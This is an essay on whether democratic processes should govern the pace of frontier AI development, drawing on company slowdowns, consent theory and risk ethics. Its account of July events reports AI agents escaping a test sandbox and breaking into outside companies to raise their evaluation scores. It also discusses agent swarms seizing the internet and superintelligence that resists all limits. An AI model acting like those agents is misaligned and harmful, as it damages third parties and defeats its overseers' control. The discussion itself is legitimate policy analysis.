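# Should democratic process constrain the pace of transformative AI?

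## What the dispute is about and who sets the pace today

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A few companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are known as frontier developers because they build the most capable AI systems. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the work was moving too fast, and who may decide its pace became a political question. Some people think that rapidly developing machines more capable than humans is legitimate only if the public has agreed to it and can slow it. Others think that faster development is better, or that the public lacks the right or the competence to set the pace. Accelerationists, at the far end of this second group, want AI developed as fast as possible.

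In this dispute, legitimacy means the right to make a decision that binds or endangers other people, whether or not the decision is a good one. A company might choose the best speed without having the right to choose it for everyone else, a right that a parliament might have even if it chose badly.

### Superintelligence, the singularity and pace

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since a system no cleverer than a good engineer might transform an economy if companies could run millions of copies of it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting machines to go further. Designing machines is mental work, so a machine that surpassed people at all mental work would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good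 called this fast self-improvement an intelligence explosion. The technological singularity is the hypothesised period in which AI improves AI so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow the change.

Philosophers disagree about whether any such period is coming. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth rates that the hypothesis needs. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. An intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad replies that quantities which grow like this for a time tend to level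 off; one famous model of 1960 implied an infinite human population by 2026. Good ideas also become harder to find as a field matures. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by adding labour and capital as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. This is a strong case against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. A burst of a few years would be enough to make pace a serious question, and the case against that is weaker, because AI systems that do research add to the labour going in, even if each hour of it yields less.

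Pace means how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems rise, which can differ widely from how fast people adopt them. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites surveys in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere in their business in 2025, though generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by that August. It concludes that most firms would lose little if frontier development slowed, since they have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, makes a similar point in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, saying that most business customers do not use the newest models. So a person can consistently want hospitals to adopt AI quickly and laboratories to develop it slowly. But slow adoption does not protect against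 the dangers of fast development. The accident that alarmed the industry in July 2026 began inside a company's own tests and did not depend on customers adopting anything.

### Three demands, and a different thing with a similar name

People who want democracy to constrain the pace do not all want the same thing. The strongest demand is authorisation, under which development may go ahead only after the public has approved it. For example, a law could forbid anyone to train a superintelligence until voters have approved it in a referendum.

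Public control is a weaker requirement. Development may go ahead as long as the public can slow or stop it at any time, for example through an agency answerable to parliament with the power to halt a training run in progress.

The weakest demand is consultation, in which the public gives its views but does not decide. A government might convene a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot to mirror the population hear evidence and deliberate. The government would not have to follow the assembly's advice.

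A moratorium, meaning a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met, does not belong to any one of the three. It amounts to authorisation if only a public vote can lift it, but a company can also impose one on itself and lift it when it likes, without involving the public.

It is often hard to tell which demand a speaker has in mind. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, contained the sentence "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." That sentence rules out the companies without naming anyone in their place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that did most to put the subject on front pages, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Consultation would satisfy that demand, and how AI is used is not quite the same as its pace. Sam Altman,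 the head of OpenAI, went further than asking for society to have a say. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. But he called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and one of those details is how society would decide.

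"Democratising AI" usually means giving many people access to it. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), distinguishes this from putting a democratic government in charge of AI or letting people vote on what an AI should do. He favours a pause, but sketches a plan for wide access as a fallback. Everyone would get a capable assistant, and developers would then repeatedly make a small improvement and give it to everyone. Each improvement must be small enough that the newest systems could not defeat all the older ones combined, so that a developer who withheld the latest version would gain no decisive advantage. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. He notes that it would need capabilities to rise slowly and someone to enforce this, so even a policy of wide access would leave open who controls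 the pace.

The two causes also attract different people. Willison (2026) records that a letter praising open models, which anyone may download and build on, came out within days of a letter about pace in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed the letter about pace, but the company was absent from the one about open models.

### How companies set the pace

A handful of companies, rather than any single office, set the speed of AI through their decisions about money, training, release and the use of their own systems.

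Frontier models need data centres full of specialised chips, which someone has to order and pay for well before training begins. The cost limits how large a model a company can attempt. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which calls this the largest public offering in history. Investors and suppliers therefore influence the pace, and they have their own interests. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down; UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

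Once the hardware is in place, executives decide when a training run starts and whether it stops. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities by training it on an enormous amount of data. It is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. A company can postpone or interrupt either stage on its own authority, including pausing one while the other continues.

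Companies decide separately whether to release a model after training it. Selling a model brings in revenue for the next one and pushes rivals to respond, but a company that withholds a model can still use it in-house. Caution in training also doesn't prevent releases. In late November 2026, at the height of the talk about slowing down, thezvi noted two new OpenAI models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter.

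The use of AI to do AI research has become the most contentious of these decisions. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. When each model helps to build its successor, a choice about how staff may use the current model also affects how soon the next one arrives. Outsiders can see a data centre or a product launch, but they have little chance of noticing when a company hands more of its research to its models, because the company doesn't have to buy or announce anything. A rule that covered only releases would not apply to this internal use.

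### The slowdowns of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, had escaped a locked testing environment. They had reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

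A week later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

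The signatories asked for less than many headlines suggested. They wanted a working way to slow AI development but left open when it should be used. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they did not call for a pause. They named "society at large" among those who might need to buy time, but did not explain how society would do so. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as rank-and-file staff. The companies responded warmly but did not commit to a date. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as expecting that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

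In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His post got 153 million views in a day and a half, according to the news site Common Dreams. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay.

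Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause pointless because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He now argued that there was plenty to study and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

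Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. They would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so his proposal falls well short of the pause that Dickens and others want.

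Altman agreed within hours and promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Common Dreams found other company heads less supportive afterwards. President Trump dismissed the need for new guardrails. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work, and later said this came at a "real competitive cost".

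Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law with speed limits on self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next. These measures are modest, since UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

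Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI preferred to measure capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparison between them hard. The larger difference from Amodei is over who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training and release, whereas OpenAI, according to UA.News, did not explain the government's role.

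### Who decided to slow down

Critics see self-interest in all this. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that training costs billions while most customers use far less than the full capacity of advanced models, so selling existing models for longer is more profitable. He also said that a slowdown invites rules that would hurt cheaper rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules written in its favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and businesses lose power over an issue once voters care about it. A slowdown can be justified even if a company profits from it, but a company that would profit whether or not it was justified is a questionable judge of how long it should last.

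For now, the companies decide when to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to pause and for how long, and Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with progress on security by January. The embedded evaluators are a partial check at best. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that the companies have not given the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Even the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have called on the laboratories to work together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They described coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

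A company does not seem to need the public's permission to stop working on a product, but every pause of this kind also requires a decision about when to start again, and restarting exposes other people to the risk. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". As things stand, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is ready to begin its postponed training run in January.

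## The argument that people exposed to the risk must agree to it

Anthropic can decide for itself when to begin its postponed training run. An old objection to this is that other people share the danger and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. Philosophers and campaigners have developed this objection into an argument with six premises.

1. Transformative AI will change nearly everyone's life deeply, and it may kill people on a large scale.
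2. Nobody can opt out of the change.
3. The change may be irreversible.
4. Building such AI is a choice, not a fate.
5. Choices of this kind belong to the people they affect.
6. At present a few companies make this one.

If all of these claims are true, the companies have no right to go ahead on their own authority, however careful they are. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the one moral claim, that such choices belong to the people they affect, while the others are claims of fact.

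It is easier to establish that people cannot opt out than that the effects would be irreversible. Someone who declines to use a chatbot would still have to live in an economy that machines had reorganised. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, describe one way the effects could become irreversible without any machine rebelling. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does at least as well as the median human at any cognitive task. Such a system would probably be good at governing too, so clubs, workplaces and public agencies would each have a reason to let it make and enforce their rules, and later they might let it choose their priorities. Each step could look sensible at the time, but the whole series could be very hard to undo.

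Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning, which societies decided not to pursue, as evidence that AGI is a choice. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, adds that governments could measure and cap the computing power that goes into AI, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He concludes that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build systems more powerful than tools, rather than let it happen "by default in a race between tech companies and nations". The pauses of 2026 showed that a single company can stop, but not that all of them can stop together, which the argument requires. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the attempt futile.

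In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let wide swaths of the world elect representatives to a new governing board. If he were not involved, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, OpenAI never created the elected board, and its directors are mostly people who have run large companies. Lazar and Pascal doubt that any board of directors could adequately represent the societies that AGI would transform. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that even the choice of goal is political. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important.

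### Permission to build

Lazar and Pascal want a "democratic greenlight" for AGI. This is a demand for authorisation, the strongest of the three demands. They complain that public debate has been only about guardrails, meaning rules that reduce the harm from a technology whose arrival everyone takes for granted. A law that requires safety tests is a guardrail, and legislators can pass one without asking whether people want AGI in the first place.

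Even if the public agreed to the risk, Lazar and Pascal think that companies could still develop AGI undemocratically, because democratic input is different from democratic control. A company might ask thousands of citizens how its models should behave and follow their advice closely, but it would still have chosen the questions and decided where advice was welcome. At many points, such as the choice of training data, the public interest will conflict with investors' returns, and Lazar and Pascal expect the investors to win. Their example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. By the same distinction, the embedded evaluators of 2026 provide input rather than control, since the companies decide how much the evaluators may see. Lazar and Pascal would add strong public oversight and a publicly funded developer that works purely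 in the public interest alongside the private ones.

They also call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI unilaterally. This is not quite self-evident, because companies make many decisions that change strangers' lives, such as closing a town's only factory, and most people do not think those strangers should get a vote.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for permission reached a much larger audience on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

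The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until most scientists agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and there is strong public "buy-in". Both conditions must be met. The requirement for public support is a pure form of the consent argument, because it would still apply if the danger were gone.

People also tend to leave this half out. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with a description of a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

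The organisers also did not define buy-in. It could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament, in one country or in all of them. Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that the developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that "we did", referring to a poll of Americans. But a poll only reports opinions and doesn't let anyone decide anything, so by Lazar and Pascal's standard it is one more input. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer who signed, asked for the public to have "a much stronger say", which consultation alone might satisfy, so people who signed the same statement may want quite different things.

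### The all-affected principle

The moral premise needs a defence, and philosophers have offered several that are easy to confuse. The most familiar is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It descends from a Roman law maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because otherwise they live under forces they can hardly control.

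A well-known difficulty with the principle is that who is affected often depends on what gets decided. A company's vote on building superintelligence may change everything for everyone if it passes but changes little for most outsiders if it fails, so nobody could list the eligible voters until the vote was over. Robert Goodin first answered this problem in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, where he proposed including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. Almost any decision could in principle affect almost anyone, so this leads to a single worldwide electorate for everything. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts that conclusion as an ideal but doubts that the world could get there from a system of sovereign states.

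Goodin's reading implies that all of humanity should vote on a village's bus timetable, which most people will find odd. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading is the only coherent one, but raises a more technical objection. Philosophers wanted the principle to draw boundaries between electorates, and on his reading it draws none. Superintelligence is an unusual case in which this hardly matters, because it would affect everyone on Earth.

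It is less clear that everyone's say should be equal. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* notes that some philosophers would give people influence in proportion to their stakes. If the danger is extinction, those stakes are close to equal, since everyone has a life to lose, but a child has more years to lose than a pensioner, and someone with an incurable disease may have more to gain from faster AI development.

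The principle covers good effects as well as bad ones, so it would give the public a say even over a harmless superintelligence that made everyone rich. Each person gets a share in a collective decision, and those who are outvoted are bound by the result.

### Consent to an imposed risk

Another defence relies on a right against being exposed to a risk of harm. Many philosophers think people have this right as well as a right against harm itself, according to Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun does not go off. Each person holds this right separately, so a majority vote does not obviously cancel it. The right does not apply if the activity turns out to carry no risk.

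Taken strictly, the right would forbid nearly everything. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and a toaster could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, warns that an unqualified right would restrict freedom drastically. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. The first applies the right only above some threshold of probability. But *Risk Ethics* observes that nobody has found a credible way to derive the threshold, and a fixed threshold would ignore how much good the activity does. The second lets people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. That may work for driving, but it couldn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to compensate.

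The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests, more promisingly, that the right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. Traffic roughly fits, because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to travel. Frontier AI fits less well, because a few thousand people impose the risk and their shareholders receive an outsized part of the gain. The developers do share the danger, since they would die too if the worst happened. They might also say that cures and cheap goods would reach everybody. Perhaps that is true, but a promise from the people who profit is not enough to make the system fair.

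In 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. If the lower figure is right, and the danger falls within ten years and is the same each year, a person's risk of death from AI is about 1 in 95 a year. This is because a 98.95 per cent chance of surviving each year gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001 guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggests a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The risk in the example is about 100 times higher. It would roughly double the average person's yearly risk of dying from all causes, which HSE estimates at about 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

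This result depends on the assumption that the risk is spread over ten years. If it is spread over Hinton's own thirty years instead, a 10 per cent chance of death comes to 1 in 285 a year, which is 35 times the limit. Over a century, it is still about ten times the limit. The chance of death over ten years would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 to fall within the limit, so someone can think Hinton's estimate is far too high and still find the risk excessive.

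Hinton's estimate is a judgement, not a calculation from past accidents, and other experts reject it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has ridiculed the idea that AI will take over the world. But Truthdig reports that two people who run AI companies put the risk above Hinton's lower figure, Amodei at 25 per cent and Musk at 20 per cent. A developer who believes numbers like those cannot defend his work by citing sceptics, because by his own estimate he is exposing everyone to a risk too high for any factory to be approved.

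HSE designed its limits for ordinary industrial hazards and calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. They can't sensibly be applied to far larger hazards. HSE also regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, extended this limit to larger accidents by assuming that doubling the death toll halves the tolerable frequency. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be once in 800 billion years, and nobody could show that any activity meets it.

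The 50-death limit goes back to the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the surrounding population, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Nobody asked each resident for consent. If everyone's consent had been necessary, a single refusal would have closed the site, and under the same rule a single refusal could block any AI system for ever. The consent argument is workable only if people can agree through representatives, as they did over Canvey Island, which means some individuals will bear a risk they voted against.

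### Freedom from domination

A person can also object to being in someone else's power, even if that power does no harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom on this objection. In his theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, repeats the classic example of a slave with a kind master, who may do as he likes all day but is still unfree because he acts only with his master's permission.

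Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the theory to superintelligence. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, that computers in control might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". He argues that making superintelligence friendly, as most researchers who worry about it try to do, would still leave people in the position of pets with a kind owner. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and stop it when they find its reasons unconvincing. A superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit it would therefore leave people unfree, however well it behaved.

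Sparrow considers the reply that engineers might guarantee good behaviour by building a machine that never wanted to harm anyone. People would still depend on its will, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would escape that dependence only if the machine could never come to want to harm them, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence. If engineers managed it, they would also lock in any mistakes they had made about people's interests. He allows that there may be circumstances in which people should accept the status of pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

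Sparrow applies the theory to the machine, but it also applies to the companies, and there it connects to the argument about risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars on trial in their streets and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son. Whatever the size of the risk, the residents had a complaint that a company could experiment on their roads at its own discretion. Frontier AI developers have that kind of discretion over far more people.

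The domination argument has a gap, however. On Pettit's account, as the philosopher Miikka Jaarte stresses, only an agent can dominate, so a system or network cannot. If the pace of AI results from a race that no participant controls, there may be nobody who dominates the public by setting it. But each company decides on its own training runs, so the complaint holds against each for its share of the danger.

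These defences support different institutions. If 60 per cent of voters in a worldwide referendum approved a superintelligence that nobody could later switch off, the vote would satisfy the all-affected principle, at least in its simple form. The 40 per cent who voted no could still object that they never agreed to the risk, and everyone, including the winners, would then live under a power they could not check. The all-affected principle and the right against risk both support authorisation, which means asking people first. Freedom from domination supports public control, because it requires that people can still say no afterwards.

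### Would printing have needed a vote?

If the consent argument applies to AI, it also seems to apply to the printing press. The press changed nearly everyone's life in Europe, and nobody could undo it or opt out of the religious wars and the science that it helped to spread. Few people today wish that it had been put to a vote. The history of licensing in England strengthens this objection, because printers needed a licence until 1695 and the authorities used this power to suppress opinions they disliked.

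A defender can reply that printing differs from AI in two relevant ways. Some heads of AI companies have said that their technology might kill everyone, which Gutenberg did not expect of his press. Printing also spread over generations, through many separate decisions to print and read particular books, so people could respond to its effects as they appeared.

This reply defends the argument from risk well, but it gives up much of the argument from being affected, because printing affected everyone too. Lazar and Pascal rely on the size of AGI's effects on economies, politics and culture, but an argument based on size alone would also have applied to the printing press. The consent argument is easier to defend if it covers only choices that are both irreversible and potentially deadly to people who cannot avoid them, which would exclude most AI products.

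### Does being affected give anyone a right to decide?

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that being affected by a decision gives a person a right to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, he argued, her answer will greatly affect all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

Nozick's example works because the woman has a right to choose whom she marries, and the rejected suitors lose nothing they had a claim to. People do have a claim to their lives, so the example defeats a crude version of the all-affected principle but not the right against risk. Nozick also thought that a community may forbid some risky activities if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. On that view, the public could halt a dangerous training run but might owe the company compensation.

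In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders, rather than giving a vote to everyone its decisions might injure. Applied to AI, this would mean that the companies need no one's vote if they endanger no one, and that if they do endanger people, even a popular vote might not excuse it. But people disagree about the danger of superintelligence, so somebody has to decide whether the risk is real and how much is too much. If the companies decide, they are judges in their own case. Under Saunders's approach, the public question becomes how much danger people will accept rather than whether they want superintelligence, but a public body still has to decide it.

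### The liberty of inventors and users

Masley argues in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that a majority able to stop whatever it dislikes is a danger to everyone else, and he criticizes much of the current talk about democratic AI on those grounds. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with very different ideas of a good life share control over how they are governed, from what he calls homogenizing democracy, in which the majority's values become everyone's. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If residents vote on everything that anyone builds there, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque.

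Masley sees the same impulse in campaigns against data centres. Protesters say that nobody is asking for the centres, although about a quarter of Americans say that they use chatbots every day. He argues that if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest do not care, the half who hate it have no right to abolish it. Inventors' liberty is at stake as well as customers'. Training a model is research, and free societies do not normally make researchers seek the public's permission.

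But Masley does not extend this objection to existential risks. He thinks citizens may curb those they never agreed to, just as they may control whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons. He also accepts unusual interventions against the concentration of power in the AI companies. So the best-developed version of the liberty objection defends chatbots and data centres but does not challenge the narrow consent argument.

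It does create trouble for the Statement on Superintelligence. Suppose scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, but the public still rejects it out of distaste. A minority who want it, perhaps because they are ill, would lose it for no better reason than the Muslims lost their mosque. Defenders of the Statement have to say that superintelligence, unlike a mosque, could not be confined to the people who want it, because even a safe one would reorganise everyone's work and government. Whether that is true depends on the system. If people who rejected it could go on living much as before, the majority would have no good reason to forbid it to others.

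### Who is the public?

People who accept the argument so far may still doubt that there is a definite public to ask. The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a law binds. An American law that capped training runs would bind companies and citizens in America, so on this view it would need the agreement of Americans. The all-affected principle would give Kenyans as good a claim as Americans, adding billions of people to the electorate.

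Uncertainty about who counts as the public complicates national decisions, though it does not help the companies, since no theory of democracy treats a few executives as the public. If American voters approved superintelligence, they would be imposing a risk on Kenyans who had no vote, much as the companies now impose one on Americans. A country that refuses does not impose that risk on foreigners. It is therefore easier for one nation to justify refusing than to justify approving on behalf of the world, though a refusal could also lead to deaths abroad that the technology would have prevented.

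A worldwide public would also include many people whom AI's critics do not have in mind when they ask for democracy. In an interview that Masley reproduces, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described how Google once set up an ethics board with nine outside members, who had no power to block anything. One of them was a conservative whose remarks on gay and transgender people had caused offence, and after a campaign against her the board collapsed within about a week. Masley has no interest in what the Taliban think a chatbot's values should be, but he says he would have to reconsider if AI came to run all of society, which is the possibility that the consent argument is about.

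Children are easier to represent than people who will live centuries from now. Goodin notes that democracies already trust parents to vote with their children's interests in mind, and that some reformers would give parents extra votes to do so. Voting on behalf of distant descendants fails because no one can know what they will want, and few people feel much responsibility for descendants they share with hundreds of other ancestors. Goodin would protect them with legal duties and perhaps a Commissioner for the Future to complain when governments neglect future people's interests.

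John Stuart Mill argued that respect for a person's choices gives no reason to respect a choice to become a slave, since that choice takes away the freedom to make later ones. Goodin applies this to electorates, arguing that each generation must be free to make its own laws, so the present one has no right to bind its successors. If he is correct, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not legitimately authorise a superintelligence that later generations would be unable to restrain or switch off.

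## How speed itself can take the decision away from the public

One generation can bind the next without deciding to, if a technology becomes impossible to undo while people are still arguing about it. The dispute is therefore about the pace of AI as well as its direction, meaning what the systems do and who benefits. Pace is more than an engineering matter because it affects how many chances voters get to change course. If two countries end up with the same machines, one after ten years and the other after fifty, the slower country will have held about ten more general elections on the way.

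### From a problem to a rule

Democracies usually regulate a new technology after a problem appears, the public learns of it, and institutions deliberate. The technology keeps changing throughout, so the resulting rule may apply to a version that companies have already replaced.

AI development can speed up long before the public learns of it. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), they estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, about 13 months after the faster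 rise began. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. He also defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also delays the public's response. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders' access still depends on company policy while lawmakers work on audit requirements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for a legal duty to report signs of self-improvement publicly, which would shorten this delay.

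Deliberation takes longer when experts disagree about what has happened. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If they are right, the acceleration could fade when spending levels off. A legislature would have to judge between these explanations without the redacted evidence, and the models would change while it waited for better data.

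### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Later they know, but by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are an example of Collingridge's dilemma. In 1900 a city could have restricted them with little disruption, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or sprawling suburbs. By 1960 people could see both, but millions of them could not get to work without driving.

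The dilemma can arise even when a technology spreads slowly, as it did with cars, which took decades to become indispensable. A faster pace makes it worse by shortening the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. If a technology becomes indispensable before people can see its effects, there may be no such period.

Slowing development helps only if people learn something in the time they gain. Many effects appear only when a lot of people use a system, so a country that slowed frontier development while its hospitals and firms adopted existing AI would probably learn more than one that froze both. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong.

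### Why speed favours executives and companies

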